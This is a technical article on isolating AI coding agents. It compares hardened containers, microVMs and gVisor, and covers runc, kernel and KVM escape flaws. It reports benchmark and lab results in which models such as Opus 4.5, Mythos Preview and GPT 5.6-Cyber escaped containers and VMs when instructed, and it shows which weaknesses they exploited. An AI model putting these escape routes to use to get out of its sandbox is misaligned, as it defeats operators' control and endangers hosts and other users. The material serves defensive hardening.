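Many projects cannot be developed without containers. The tests may start a database in one, or the agent's task may be to change a Dockerfile, which contains the instructions Docker uses to build an image. An agent in a hardened container can't start containers or build images, because it has no Docker daemon to use and the hardening removed the administrative privileges needed to start one.

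Developers usually get around this by mounting the host's Docker socket or by running a second Docker daemon inside the container (Docker-in-Docker). The standard Docker-in-Docker setup requires privileged mode. Docker's *Comparing Different Approaches to Sandboxing* (2026) concludes that this "dramatically weakens the isolation" and makes it tricky to isolate agents completely with containers alone. The article ends by advertising Docker's VM-based product, but its point about privileged mode still holds. Using Docker from inside a container is a routine task, yet it is what most often leads people to weaken the container, and the usual fixes remove nearly all the protection that the other steps added.

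Less drastic options are to start the database outside the sandbox and give the agent only its network address, and to leave image builds to a separate build service. This works if the agent rarely changes the container setup, but it slows down an agent that has to try a Dockerfile, read the error and try again. The build service also runs whatever the agent wrote.

Another option is Sysbox, which starts containers that can run Docker inside them without privileged mode. It uses user namespaces and emulates some of the files used to read and change kernel settings. Docker includes it in Docker Desktop and claims minimal impact on function and performance. Containers under Sysbox still share a kernel with one another, so it does not solve the problem of kernel flaws. A VM with its own Docker daemon avoids both the privileged container on the host and the shared socket.

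### Flaws in the program that starts containers

All these settings depend on the program that applies them, called a container runtime. Docker and Kubernetes usually use runc, which creates the namespaces, assembles the file tree, drops capabilities and then starts the container's first process. While doing this, runc normally has root privileges on the host and handles files from the container's image, so a mistake can leave the container with access to something that belongs to the host.

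A flaw in a container runtime such as runc is easier to fix than a kernel flaw, because a new version takes effect the next time runc runs, without a reboot. Attackers also have fewer chances to exploit it, because runc is active only when someone starts a container or runs another command in an existing one. With coding agents, however, runc can be active constantly, since some tools use it to pass each of the agent's commands into the container.

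The 2019 flaw, CVE-2019-5736, let a malicious container overwrite the host's copy of runc, so that the attacker's code ran as root the next time runc started. The patch made runc run from a protected temporary copy of itself, so that the container couldn't reach the original. The 2024 flaw, CVE-2024-21626, let a container reach the host's files through a handle to a host directory that runc had left open. The patched version closes such handles before the container's program starts and checks that the program's working directory is inside the container.

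Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, disclosed three more flaws on 5 November 2025. All three involve `/proc`, a directory of virtual files through which programs read and change kernel settings. Writing to some of these files can run code on the host or crash it, so runc is supposed to shield them. Two of the flaws, CVE-2025-31133 and CVE-2025-52565, let an attacker who interfered with the container's setup gain write access to a shielded file. The third, CVE-2025-52881, let an attacker redirect runc's own writes and could also keep runc from applying the container's AppArmor or SELinux restrictions.

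According to Sarai, Docker's default AppArmor profile blocks the first flaw but not the second, and SELinux probably blocks the second but not the first. An attacker who also uses the third flaw can get past both modules. Running as an ordinary user, or mapping container root to one, protects better against the first two flaws, because ordinary file permissions then prevent the write. For the third, Sarai lists only rootless containers, which block most of the harmful writes because runc itself no longer has root's powers. LXC, another container system, had similar bugs, but its developers do not treat them as security issues because their policy is that a container without a user namespace is already fundamentally insecure.

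To use any of the three, an attacker must be able to influence how a container starts, which in practice means supplying a malicious image or Dockerfile. An agent inside a container that its developer built from a trusted image could not have carried out the attack alone. But cloned projects often include their own Dockerfile. A tool that builds the sandbox from that file creates the risk before the agent has done anything, and an agent with access to Docker can be tricked into building it later.

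The November release contained more than 20 patches. They changed how runc looks up files and attaches them to the container, so that it can detect another process swapping something midway. The maintainers also audited every place where runc writes to a file. The third flaw shows why the changes were so extensive. It was a refinement of an earlier flaw, CVE-2019-19921, whose fix checked that runc was writing to a genuine `/proc` file, but not that it was the right one. Sarai says the maintainers knew about the gap, had discussed it at conferences and were still working on a fuller fix when others reported the flaw.

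Such deep changes had side effects. With early versions of the patches, runc sometimes failed to start a container on a busy machine, about 3% of the time in Sarai's deliberately extreme test. The public release retries more often to avoid this. Ubuntu's *USN-7851-2* (2025), issued on 24 November, fixes regressions that Ubuntu's earlier security update for runc had introduced. Operators have some reason to test such updates before installing them everywhere, but two of these flaws affected every known version of runc.

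### How SandboxEscapeBench works

A weakness matters more if an agent can find and use it without help. In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, and the University of Oxford published SandboxEscapeBench to measure whether agents can do this. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) describes the benchmark's 18 tasks. Four concern orchestration (Kubernetes and related software), eight concern the container runtime and its settings, and six concern the kernel.

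In each task, the model gets a shell inside a container and has to read a secret file on the machine outside. That machine is a VM, so a successful escape does no real harm. The team introduced one known weakness per task and wrote a reference solution to prove that the task was solvable. The model is told that it is in a container and has to get out, but not what the weakness is. In most tasks it starts as root. It has an internet connection but no search tool.

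A security expert rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long it would take a professional, from under ten minutes (level 1) to one or two hours (level 5). Two other experts rated the tasks independently and mostly agreed to within one level.

The results therefore measure how well models exploit known mistakes when someone asks them to. None of the tasks requires finding an unknown flaw or escaping from a VM. Nothing monitors the model, so it can succeed without avoiding detection. The tests don't include a fully patched and carefully configured host, and the success rates don't measure how often an agent would try to escape during ordinary work.

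### Results for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5

The first round covered nine models, with five attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. (A token is a unit of text, often a short word or part of one.) GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Both escaped every time at levels 1 and 2. At level 3 both succeeded in 40% of attempts, and Marchand and colleagues report no successes at levels 4 and 5.

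Their full results contain an exception, in which Opus 4.5 succeeded in two of five attempts at one level-5 task involving the 2017 eBPF flaw. During development, Opus 4.5 had solved this task through Dirty COW, an older flaw in the same kernel, and the team then changed the setup to prevent that. The two successes may also have relied on Dirty COW, but the paper doesn't make this clear.

Smaller models did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 18% of attempts and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B in 16%. GPT-5.2, although newer than GPT-5, succeeded in only 27%, and in 92% of its failed attempts it stopped before reaching the token limit. Low scores like this one partly reflect how readily a model keeps trying, which a different prompt could change. Many attempts cost around a dollar, so an attacker who fails once can afford to try again.

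Marchand and colleagues also ran GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 with a hint that named the weakness. The hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success rate on hard tasks, but it hardly helped GPT-5 once that model had a reasonable number of tokens. Recognising the weakness was therefore a large part of the difficulty, at least for Opus 4.5. An attacker who injects instructions into text the agent reads could also name the weakness there.

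Models also escaped in ways the team had not planned. Two of the four unintended routes found during development used default login credentials on the surrounding VM, which the container could reach over the network. Dropping capabilities or filtering system calls would not have stopped either. Anthropic's example configuration would have blocked both, because it removes the container's network access and lets it communicate only through a proxy. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* treats the episode as a sign that such gaps appear easily even when security-conscious people build the setup.

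### The update with Claude Mythos Preview

Within two months of publication, Marchand and colleagues tested several newer models and raised the limit to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, escaped at least once in each of the 18 tasks and succeeded in 84% of all attempts. It did worst at level 4, where it succeeded in three of ten attempts. The other new models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 64% to 68% of attempts overall and in none at level 4.

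The paper compares Mythos Preview's 100% with 56% for Opus 4.5, which differs from the 0.49 given earlier because the two figures measure different things. The 0.49 is the share of planned attempts in which Opus 4.5 succeeded, 44 of 90. (Six of the 90 produced no score, and leaving them out gives the 0.52 in the full results.) The paper calls the 56% a share of samples, meaning attempts, but it matches the share of tasks that Opus 4.5 solved at least once, 10 of 18. The paper's 100% for Mythos Preview is calculated the same way. The rise was therefore from 56% to 100% of tasks solved at least once, or from 0.49 to 0.84 of attempts.

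Better models account for only part of that rise. In the first round, success grew roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so a fortyfold increase in budget would probably have helped Opus 4.5 too. The comparison shows roughly what an attacker with a new model and a large budget can do, but it overstates the difference between the models.

Mythos Preview might have scored even higher if it had crashed fewer sandboxes. In all 14 of its failed attempts, the environment stopped responding, usually after an exploit went wrong. The team counts these as failures on the grounds that a crash in a real deployment would attract attention and end the attack. Across the new models, 18 attempts crashed the whole VM, not just the container. On a real host, a failed kernel exploit could also take down every other container on the machine.

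### Which step answers which weakness

The table groups the 18 tasks by type of weakness and shows numbers of attempts, calculated from the success rates that Marchand and colleagues report for each task. Totals vary because a few attempts produced no score. Mythos Preview had the larger token budget.

| Weakness (number of tasks) | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Mythos Preview | What answers it |
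|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged mode or a mounted Docker socket (2) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | Use neither |
| Excess capabilities (3) | 14 of 15 | 13 of 13 | 14 of 15 | Drop all capabilities |
| A writable host folder or access to the host's processes (2) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | Share only the project folder and keep Docker's separate process list |
| Excess Kubernetes permissions (1) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Give the agent's account no right to create containers |
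| runc flaws of 2019 and 2024 (2) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 8 of 10 | Update runc |
| Flaws in Kubernetes and related software (3) | 0 of 15 | 0 of 12 | 8 of 15 | Update the software |
| Kernel flaws behind a function that settings can block (3) | 0 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 13 of 15 | Keep the seccomp filter, drop capabilities and patch the host |
| Kernel flaws that ordinary operations can trigger (2) | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 | No setting; only patching and rebooting |

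The first four rows are configuration mistakes, and even the older models almost always escaped through them. An operator can avoid all four without losing anything the agent needs, unless the agent has to run its own containers. These tasks matter most for judging an ordinary developer's setup because, as AISI points out, such mistakes easily arise in developer tools and quickly built prototypes. An agent in a privileged container should be treated as having root on the host.

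Updating runc and the Kubernetes software fixes the flaws in them. None of the nine models in the first round exploited either runc flaw, but Mythos Preview later succeeded in eight of ten attempts. An operator who decided in March that an old runc was an acceptable risk, because no model could exploit it, would have been wrong by the time Mythos Preview was tested.

The last two rows group the kernel flaws by whether a setting could have blocked them. The seccomp filter blocks the control-group and eBPF flaws, and dropping capabilities blocks the one in packet sockets. The final row contains Dirty COW and Dirty Pipe, which need only ordinary file and memory operations, so neither a filter nor an unprivileged account keeps an agent from reaching the faulty code. Sharing fewer files with the host leaves less for an attacker to alter, but only patching the kernel removes the flaw.

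For this reason, Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with a restricted container inside the VM to remove privileges the software doesn't need.

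## What a virtual machine adds, what it costs and when to choose it

A VM gives the agent its own kernel, so it doesn't share the host's. The host still runs the software that provides the VM's virtual hardware, such as its disk and network card, and a flaw in that software could let the agent escape.

### A file read and a network packet, from guest to host

Suppose the agent runs a project's tests in a VM on a Linux host, and one of the tests reads a file. The system call goes to the guest kernel, which looks the file up in its own filesystem and page cache. If the contents are not in memory, the guest kernel requests a numbered block from its disk. The guest's disk driver writes this request into memory that the host can also read, then signals the simulated disk. The signal makes the processor stop running the guest and switch to KVM, the hypervisor inside the host's kernel. KVM notifies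 the VMM, which checks that the block lies within the disk, reads the data from a disk-image file on the host and copies it into the guest's memory.

The host's filesystem code runs only at the last step, when the VMM reads from a file that it opened itself. Code in the guest can choose the block number but cannot name a file on the host. Shared folders are an exception, because a service on the host opens host files at the guest's request.

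A network packet reaches more of the host. The guest kernel builds the packet and passes it to the simulated network card. The VMM then usually writes it to a TAP device, a virtual network interface in the host's kernel, and the packet goes through much of the same routing and firewall code as the host's own traffic. Some VMMs process packets themselves, using a library such as libslirp, which opens ordinary connections for the guest. An attacker who exploits a flaw in libslirp gains control of the VMM process but not of the host's kernel.

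On a Mac, Apple's Hypervisor framework does the work of KVM, and the VMM and its simulated devices again run as host software.

Huici, who runs a company that sells VM hosting, estimates in *The Mighty (micro)Virtual Machine* that a VM's security depends on about 250,000 lines of code and a container's on about 40 million. The lower figure covers only the hypervisor and leaves out the VMM and the host's network code, which both handle data the guest controls. A VM exposes far less of the host than a container does, but these figures overstate the difference.

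### What an attacker gains with guest root

An agent that exploited Copy Fail inside a VM would alter cached files in the guest and become root there. The host has a separate page cache, so its files would be unaffected.

Edera, a company that sells VM isolation for Kubernetes, tested its own product against the 18 container escapes from SandboxEscapeBench. Edera's *Container Escape Benchmark* describes a workload that had every capability and whose configuration requested sharing the host's list of processes. When the testers used the control-group feature that makes a kernel run a program as root, the guest's kernel handled the request and the host was unaffected. Edera reports that its product blocked 16 of the escapes and mitigated one. The remaining escape worked because the operator had mounted the host's whole file tree in the VM. The testers used that mount to read the host's password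 file and change its scheduled jobs.

The page's headline of "zero escapes" therefore holds only without that mount. Edera also ran only 14 of the 18 scenarios live and judged the other four from its product's design. All 18 are ways out of a container, so the test is easy for any VM and is a weak measure of how hard the VM itself is to break. In a harder trial, Edera gave Claude Opus 4.6 root access in a guest, the product's documentation and several days to get out, and the model failed. That is better evidence, though it covers only one model and comes from the company that sells the product.

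An attacker with root in the guest can reach the host only through a flaw in the host code that serves the guest or through a connection that the operator left too open, such as Edera's mount. Many known escapes require guest root, so an agent running as an ordinary user would have to exploit the guest kernel before using them. This is a good reason to withhold root when the task doesn't need it.

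### VM escapes from 2015 to 2026

The table lists well-known flaws that let code in a guest attack its host.

| Year and flaw | Faulty part | Years undetected | What the attacker needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, VENOM (CVE-2015-3456) | Simulated floppy drive in QEMU | About 11 | Guest root |
| 2021, CVE-2021-29657 | KVM's nested virtualization on AMD | Under 1 | Guest root and nested virtualization |
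| 2025, CVE-2025-22224 and two related flaws | VMware's VMM, host kernel and file sharing | Unclear | Administrator's rights in the guest |
| 2026, ITScape (CVE-2026-46316) | KVM's interrupt handling on Arm | About 2 | Control of a guest on an Arm host |
| 2026, Januscape (CVE-2026-53359) | KVM's shadow page tables | 16 | Guest root and nested virtualization |
| 2026, Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561) | KVM's shadow page tables | Nearly 6 | Guest root and nested virtualization |
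| 2026, PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999) | Host kernel's IPv4 networking | Over 10 | A virtual network card; sources disagree about guest root |

VENOM was a flaw in QEMU, the most widely used open-source VMM. QEMU simulated a floppy drive even though hardly any VM needed one in 2015, and the code for the simulated drive let a guest write past the end of a buffer. Removing the drive from a VM's configuration did not remove the faulty code.

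The 2021 flaw was in KVM itself. Felix Wilhelm of Google's Project Zero showed that a guest could change a data structure after KVM had checked it and before KVM used it. He gave the first public account of a KVM escape that did not depend on a flaw in the VMM.

Attackers were already using the three VMware flaws when Broadcom, VMware's owner, fixed them in March 2025. One let a guest administrator run code in the VMM process. Another let code in that process break out into the host's kernel, past the restrictions VMware had added as a second barrier. The third leaked the VMM's memory through the shared-folder feature.

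Three of the flaws in the table require nested virtualization, which lets a VM run other VMs inside it. Normally the processor translates a guest's memory addresses into the host's. SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* explains that nested virtualization forces KVM to use an older method, in which it maintains "shadow" translation tables in software, and that few people had reviewed this code. According to The Hacker News (2026), the Zapscape flaw arose because KVM checked that the top-level table was still valid before it freed memory for new tables, and freeing that memory could invalidate the table it had just checked. The fix moved the check to after the memory is freed.

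Turning off nested virtualization blocks both Januscape and Zapscape, and it would not affect most coding agents, because Docker containers run in a VM without it. Android emulators and other VMs inside the guest do need it. Turning it off is useful because patches can be slow to arrive. *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (Arnold, 2026) listed fixes for all seven supported Ubuntu releases as pending five days after disclosure. It also warned that any user on the host who is allowed to start VMs could exploit Januscape to become root, so an agent's container should not have access to `/dev/kvm`, the file through which programs use KVM.

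Neither flaw was known to be a practical threat when it was disclosed. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* (2026) reported no known real attacks using Januscape, and the code published with it only crashed the host. Hyunwoo Kim, who found ITScape, Januscape and Zapscape, published a full escape for Zapscape, but he cautioned, as quoted by The Hacker News, that it would need adapting to work in a real cloud.

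### PwnEscape

PwnEscape, disclosed in October 2026, exploited a flaw in how the host's kernel handled packet checksums. It required neither nested virtualization nor a fault in KVM. To save work, a VM can leave a packet's checksum for the host's kernel to calculate and write in. According to Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape*, the kernel did not properly check where the guest wanted the checksum written, so a guest could make it overwrite the packet's header-length field. The kernel had already checked the header and did not check it again. It therefore copied 60 bytes from a 28-byte packet and sent the extra 32 bytes of host memory out in the network traffic.

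Paulos Yibelo found the flaw during a security contest held by Vercel, a hosting company that runs customers' code in Firecracker microVMs. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* describes how he later turned the leak into a way to read and write host memory and used it to run code as root on a Firecracker VM's host.

According to Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud*, Vercel confirmed a leak of host memory on its production servers, but the full takeover happened only on the researchers' own lab machines. Cybernews' earlier *Massive zero-day* (2026) went further, reporting a complete escape that gave access to other customers' VMs and for which Vercel paid its maximum award of $50,000. Clubic says the attacker needs elevated privileges in the guest, while Cybernews says none are needed. The official severity scores, 9.3 and 8.8, also differ on whether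 privileges are required.

The search took three days, and its queries to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost under $700, though people directed it and checked the results. Amazon said its cloud services were unaffected. Anyone running their own VMs on a vulnerable host had to patch the host's kernel and reboot, just as for a container flaw. At the end of October, SUSE and Ubuntu were still preparing fixes.

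### Google's rewards for breaking KVM

Since 2024 Google has paid for new KVM flaws through its kvmCTF programme. *Virtual Escape; Real Reward* (2024) lists rewards of $250,000 for a full escape, $100,000 for writing to any host memory address, $20,000 for crashing the host and $10,000 for the most limited kind of memory read. Kim received $250,000 for Januscape, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026).

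The size of the top reward suggests that Google considers a KVM escape rare and serious. But the programme covers only KVM, on a machine with a single guest. It excludes flaws in QEMU or in the host's network code, such as VENOM and PwnEscape, so the rewards are a poor guide to the security of a complete VM setup.

### An AI agent that escaped from QEMU three times

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes the most relevant experiment for coding agents. A researcher at the security company asked a preview of OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber to break out of an ordinary QEMU and KVM virtual machine and read a file on the Debian 12 host.

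The agent first used Januscape, writing its own exploit and crashing the host after about an hour. The researcher counted this as an escape because he had no doubt that a little more work would have made it succeed. After he updated the kernel, the agent escaped through libslirp by combining a known flaw that Debian 12 had not fixed with one that the library's developers had fixed without labelling it a security problem. He then rebuilt QEMU and libslirp from the latest source code and removed the features he did not need. About 12 hours later, the agent had a working escape that combined four flaws in QEMU, KVM and libslirp, three of them previously unknown.

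The setup helped the agent. The agent ran on the host and logged in to the VM from there, so it could study the host's software, which an agent confined to the guest could not do. Debian 12 is an older release that receives some fixes late, and the researcher had switched off the kernel's protections against processor flaws. The agent was also explicitly told to escape. Even so, the third escape used flaws that no update could have fixed at the time, and a VM with default settings is not a reliable way to hold a capable agent that is trying to get out.

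Some precautions did work. The agent found a serious flaw in QEMU's display code but could not use it because the VM had no display. AppArmor blocked an attack through the host's printing service. When the researcher repeated the experiment with Firecracker, the agent used kernel flaws to crash the host but did not escape. He thinks it might have escaped with more time.

### Processor side channels

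A guest can sometimes read the host's secrets without taking control of any host software. Processors speed up programs by predicting what they will do next, and these predictions affect timing in ways that other code on the same processor can measure. Researchers at ETH Zurich showed with VMScape (CVE-2025-40300) that a guest could influence these predictions while the VMM was running and slowly read the VMM's memory. The attack affected AMD's Zen processors and some older Intel models.

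According to CyberBivash (2025), the Linux fix for VMScape clears the processor's stored predictions when control passes from the guest to the VMM. VMScape leaks data but does not let the guest run code on the host, so it matters most where the VMM holds something valuable, such as a disk-encryption key. In the Trail of Bits experiment, the agent noticed that the host's protections against processor flaws were off and tried to use those flaws to read host memory, but the results were too unreliable to use. It is still sensible to leave those protections on for a machine that runs untrusted agents.

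### Firecracker, Kata Containers and gVisor

Amazon built Firecracker to run thousands of small, short-lived programs on one server. It simulates little more than a disk, a network card, a serial port and a direct channel to the host, and it leaves out features such as access to graphics cards. A companion program, the jailer, starts Firecracker as an unprivileged process with its own namespaces, a restricted file tree and a seccomp filter, so an attacker who takes over the VMM is still confined on the host. Yibelo ran Firecracker as root without the jailer, which is not how Amazon intends people to use it. The jailer would have restricted the code he ran in the Firecracker process, but it is less clear that the jailer would stop an attacker who can already write to the host's memory.

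Kata Containers works through the interface that Kubernetes uses for containers. The operator asks for a container as usual, and Kata starts a small VM with its own kernel and runs the container inside. This suits a team that already uses Kubernetes and wants stronger isolation without changing its tools. Kata can use several VMMs, including QEMU and Firecracker, and its exposure to attack depends partly on which one the operator picks.

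gVisor, from Google, needs no VM. Its main component, the Sentry, is a user-space kernel written in Go that answers most of the sandbox's system calls itself. shayon.dev puts the number of Linux calls it reimplements at around 200, while the Sentry makes only about 70 kinds of call to the host. A separate process, the Gofer, opens files for it. An attacker must first find a fault in the Sentry and then escape from it using that small set of host calls. Go also prevents many of the memory errors behind the kernel flaws described earlier.

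gVisor reduces compatibility and speed. A program fails if it depends on a system call that gVisor lacks, and every call is slower because it goes through the Sentry. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young et al., 2019) reported that simple system calls were 2.2 times slower under gVisor and file opens 216 times slower. gVisor's developers have since rewritten the code that handles both, so those figures are too high for current versions. Opening many small files is still slow, which slows the installation of JavaScript packages because it consists mostly of such opens.

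gVisor has one practical advantage over a microVM in the cloud. Most rented servers are themselves VMs, so a microVM on such a server needs nested virtualization, which some providers don't offer and which Januscape required. gVisor runs without it.

### Docker Sandboxes, and what a Mac already provides

In January 2026, Docker launched a version of Docker Sandboxes that gives each agent its own microVM (Docker, 2026). According to Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026), the sandboxes use Docker's own VMM rather than Firecracker. The VMM runs on Apple's Hypervisor framework on macOS, Microsoft's equivalent on Windows and KVM on Linux.

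Each microVM has its own Docker daemon, so the agent can build images and start containers without reaching the host's daemon. The agent has root in the guest. Deleting the sandbox also deletes every image the agent downloaded. Sandboxes never share image layers, so a Copy Fail attack in one cannot alter a program that another runs.

Ordinary Docker containers on a Mac already run inside a Linux VM, which keeps an exploit of a Linux kernel flaw from reaching macOS. Several of the agent sandboxes that Prasakis compared are containers that rely on this VM, which Docker Desktop, Colima or Podman supplies. But all the containers share the VM, so an agent that becomes root in it can read the other containers' data and any Mac folder that the developer has shared with the VM, including folders meant for a different project. Separate microVMs prevent this. Apple's Containerization framework, announced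 in 2025, gives every container its own small VM, with its own kernel, filesystem and network address.

### The cost of running twenty agents

Firecracker's developers promise that each VMM will use at most 5 MiB of memory and that a VM can boot in 125 milliseconds. According to Docker's article, these figures do not apply to Docker's own product. Running 20 agents, each with its own Firecracker process, would need up to 100 MiB for those processes, which hardly matters on a modern machine.

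If each agent gets 4 GiB of memory for its compilers, tests and databases, the 20 guests reserve 80 GiB, about 800 times as much as the monitors. The "micro" in microVM describes the VMM, as Huici notes, so a 10 GB Ubuntu image started under Firecracker still counts as a microVM.

Twenty containers limited to 4 GiB each could also use 80 GiB, but only if they all reached the limit at once. Memory that one container releases is immediately available to the others. A VM also starts out using little memory, because the host normally assigns it only when the guest first uses it. But the guest kernel then fills spare memory with cached files and does not return it to the host unless the operator sets up a mechanism for that. Each guest also keeps its own copy of files that containers would share. On disk, 20 Docker Sandboxes that each download a 2 GB image use 40 GB, while 20 containers built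 on that image would use 2 GB plus their changes.

Start-up time matters more for a service that creates a sandbox for every short task than for a coding session that lasts hours. Huici cites a 2017 experiment in which his team started a VM in about 4 milliseconds, compared with about 150 for a Docker container on the same machine. The VM contained a specially reduced system, so an agent's full Linux environment would take longer. Services often avoid the wait by booting a VM once, installing its dependencies, saving a snapshot and then starting copies from it.

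Good independent measurements of build times are hard to find. Docker's article compares one build of a website on the author's Mac, which took 1 minute 45 seconds outside the sandbox and 1 minute 29 seconds inside. The author belongs to Docker's programme for expert users and treats the difference as noise. More importantly, Docker builds on a Mac normally run in a Linux VM anyway, so the test probably compared one VM with another and cannot show how much virtualization slows a build. The test did reveal an incompatibility between a build component that expected 4 KB memory pages and the sandbox, which used 16 KB. The author spent half an hour finding out that this was why a successful build had ended with an error.

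### Choosing a boundary

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim guidance on AI agents on 20 August 2026. According to DIGIT, the NCSC's isolation scale runs from an agent that shares a machine with other software, without isolation, to an agent on dedicated hardware. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC recommends robust sandboxes for higher-risk uses. The choice between a virtual machine and a container depends on who supplies the code and what else an attacker could reach from the host.

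A hardened container is easiest to justify on a single developer's laptop. The s1ngularity script stole files that it could read, and a container holding only the project folder would have hidden the developer's keys from it just as well as a VM would. The container also starts faster and uses less memory than a VM, and no other customers are at risk if it fails. A container is a reasonable choice for an agent that works under supervision on a familiar project and never needs Docker, particularly on a Mac, where a VM already separates the container from macOS.

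On Linux, only the host's kernel separates an agent in the same container from the developer's account. A microVM is the better default there if the agent works unattended or reads text from strangers. On any system, it is the better choice for an agent that needs root or its own Docker daemon. NVIDIA also recommends a separate kernel for agent sandboxes. Most developers' machines can spare 4 GiB of memory for one VM, and the inconvenience of setting it up is likely to matter more than the loss of speed.

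A continuous integration (CI) runner automatically builds and tests each proposed change to a codebase. If it accepts pull requests from the public, anyone can run code on it. A container is still enough if the runner is a VM that the provider creates for one job and then destroys, as GitHub's standard hosted runners are. An attacker who escapes the container reaches a machine that will soon be deleted, and running a second VM inside the first would need nested virtualization.

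That argument doesn't hold for a permanent machine that runs one job after another in containers. An attacker who escapes one job's container can wait for the next job, which may belong to a maintainer and carry credentials for publishing the software. Such a machine should start a fresh VM for every job and turn off nested virtualization.

For a service running many customers' agents, the main argument for containers is cost. If each customer's agents need 80 GiB of reserved memory but use a quarter of it, VMs can make the service several times more expensive to run. An operator with a dedicated security team can also patch and restart its hosts much faster than an ordinary developer. Containers are defensible if each customer has a separate VM or server and the containers only divide that customer's own agents, because an agent that escapes its container then exposes no other customer.

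Different customers' agents should not run in ordinary containers on a shared kernel, since one flaw like Copy Fail could expose all of them. For short tasks, gVisor is a serious alternative to a VM. Anthropic runs the code that Claude writes in its claude.ai chat service in gVisor containers on isolated infrastructure, with a temporary filesystem for each session. For longer sessions that need full Linux compatibility, a microVM with few devices and a jailed VMM is the stronger choice. PwnEscape crossed that kind of boundary through the host's network code, so the operator still has to patch hosts quickly. Dedicated machines may be worth the cost for customers with especially sensitive code.

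## Sharing files and tools with the host

A developer who runs an agent in a VM still has to get the project in, test the result and get the changes out. Each step needs a connection to the host, where a program opens files, accepts traffic or approves logins at the guest's request. An attacker can misuse that program without finding a flaw in the hypervisor.

*Coding Agents in KVM* (2026), a design for running agents in ordinary Linux VMs, treats every project, session and credential in the guest as exposed. The level of protection therefore depends on what the developer connects to the guest.

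### Shared folders

Agent VMs commonly access the project through a shared folder, often using virtio-fs. Because a service on the host opens the real files, a change on either side appears on the other. According to QNX's *Filesystem Sharing*, the documentation for one such system, the host controls which directories are shared, and the guest controls only where they appear in its file tree.

SideKernel automatically shares the folder the developer starts it from, with write access, because an agent running directly on the Mac would have that folder too. A developer who starts it in their home directory would therefore share everything there, including their SSH keys. It is safer to share one project folder and to move any passwords out of it first, but a project that uses files from a neighbouring folder won't build until the developer shares those as well.

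If the agent needs an extra file, it can run a SideKernel command in the guest to request it, and a dialog on the Mac asks the user to approve. Prasakis found this easier than the method in three competing products, where the user has to open another terminal and type the sandbox's name and the file's path. A process with root access in the guest can send any number of requests but can't answer the dialog. The protection still depends on the user reading each request, and Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts.

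The service on the host also has to handle symbolic links, which are files that redirect to another path. An agent could create a link in the project folder that points to a private folder elsewhere on the host. If the service checks the link's own location before following it, the check passes and the agent gets access to files in the private folder. Anthropic advises developers to resolve links first and check the resulting path.

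### SharedRoot

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent for office work. In its local mode on a Mac, it ran commands in a Linux VM under an unprivileged account, and the user chose which folders to connect. On 23 July 2026, the company Accomplish AI disclosed a weakness in this design and named it SharedRoot. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026), the VM had the Mac's entire file tree mounted with write access, where only the guest's root account could see it. A background service then gave the agent's account access to only the connected folders.

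Only the guest kernel's permission checks kept the agent away from the rest of the Mac. The researchers had the agent exploit CVE-2026-46331, the traffic-control flaw from June, to become root in the guest. The VM let ordinary users create user namespaces, which gave the agent the capability that the flaw requires. Although the hypervisor worked correctly, the agent could then read and write whatever the logged-in Mac user could, including SSH keys and cloud credentials, without a permission prompt.

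Anthropic's May article on containment said that the VM could access only the selected workspace and the `.claude` folder. That may have been true for the user account the agent normally used. The article also says that the guest enforces four of the VM's six main isolation mechanisms, and that Anthropic kept these four minimal because the two outside the guest would still work if an attacker gained root in the guest. According to Accomplish AI, the limit on folders did not hold against an attacker with guest root.

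The figure of 500,000 affected users comes from Accomplish AI itself. Techzine describes it as an estimate of how many Mac users ran Cowork locally before Anthropic's update and were potentially vulnerable. The press reports don't explain how Accomplish AI arrived at the figure, and they describe a demonstration by researchers, not attacks on those users.

Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no fix for the local mode. The version of Cowork released afterwards ran tasks in the cloud by default, which avoids the problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* noted, however, that people who chose local mode were still exposed. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, new desktop tasks on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans now run in the cloud, while tasks started on a user's own computer before 6 October still run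 locally.

In the cloud version, root in the guest no longer gives access to the Mac's disk. The session has to request local files through the desktop app, and can get only those in connected folders. But Anthropic's servers process every file the agent opens, and the session can't reach the user's home or company network. A developer whose tests need an internal database would find the network restriction hard to accept.

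SharedRoot shows that the host must enforce the limits of a share, because guest root can undo any limit set inside the guest. Accomplish AI recommended disabling user namespaces, tightening the seccomp filter and stopping the kernel from loading modules automatically, all of which would make it harder to become root in the guest. It also recommended sharing only the connected folders, which would leave guest root with little to gain. As a fallback, the company suggested mounting the whole disk read-only, which would prevent changes but still let guest root read the SSH keys.

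Oren Yomtov, who led the research, argued that faster patching can't solve the problem because kernel flaws of this kind will keep appearing. The disclosure of six page-cache flaws within eight weeks in 2026 supports his argument.

### Files that host programs run later

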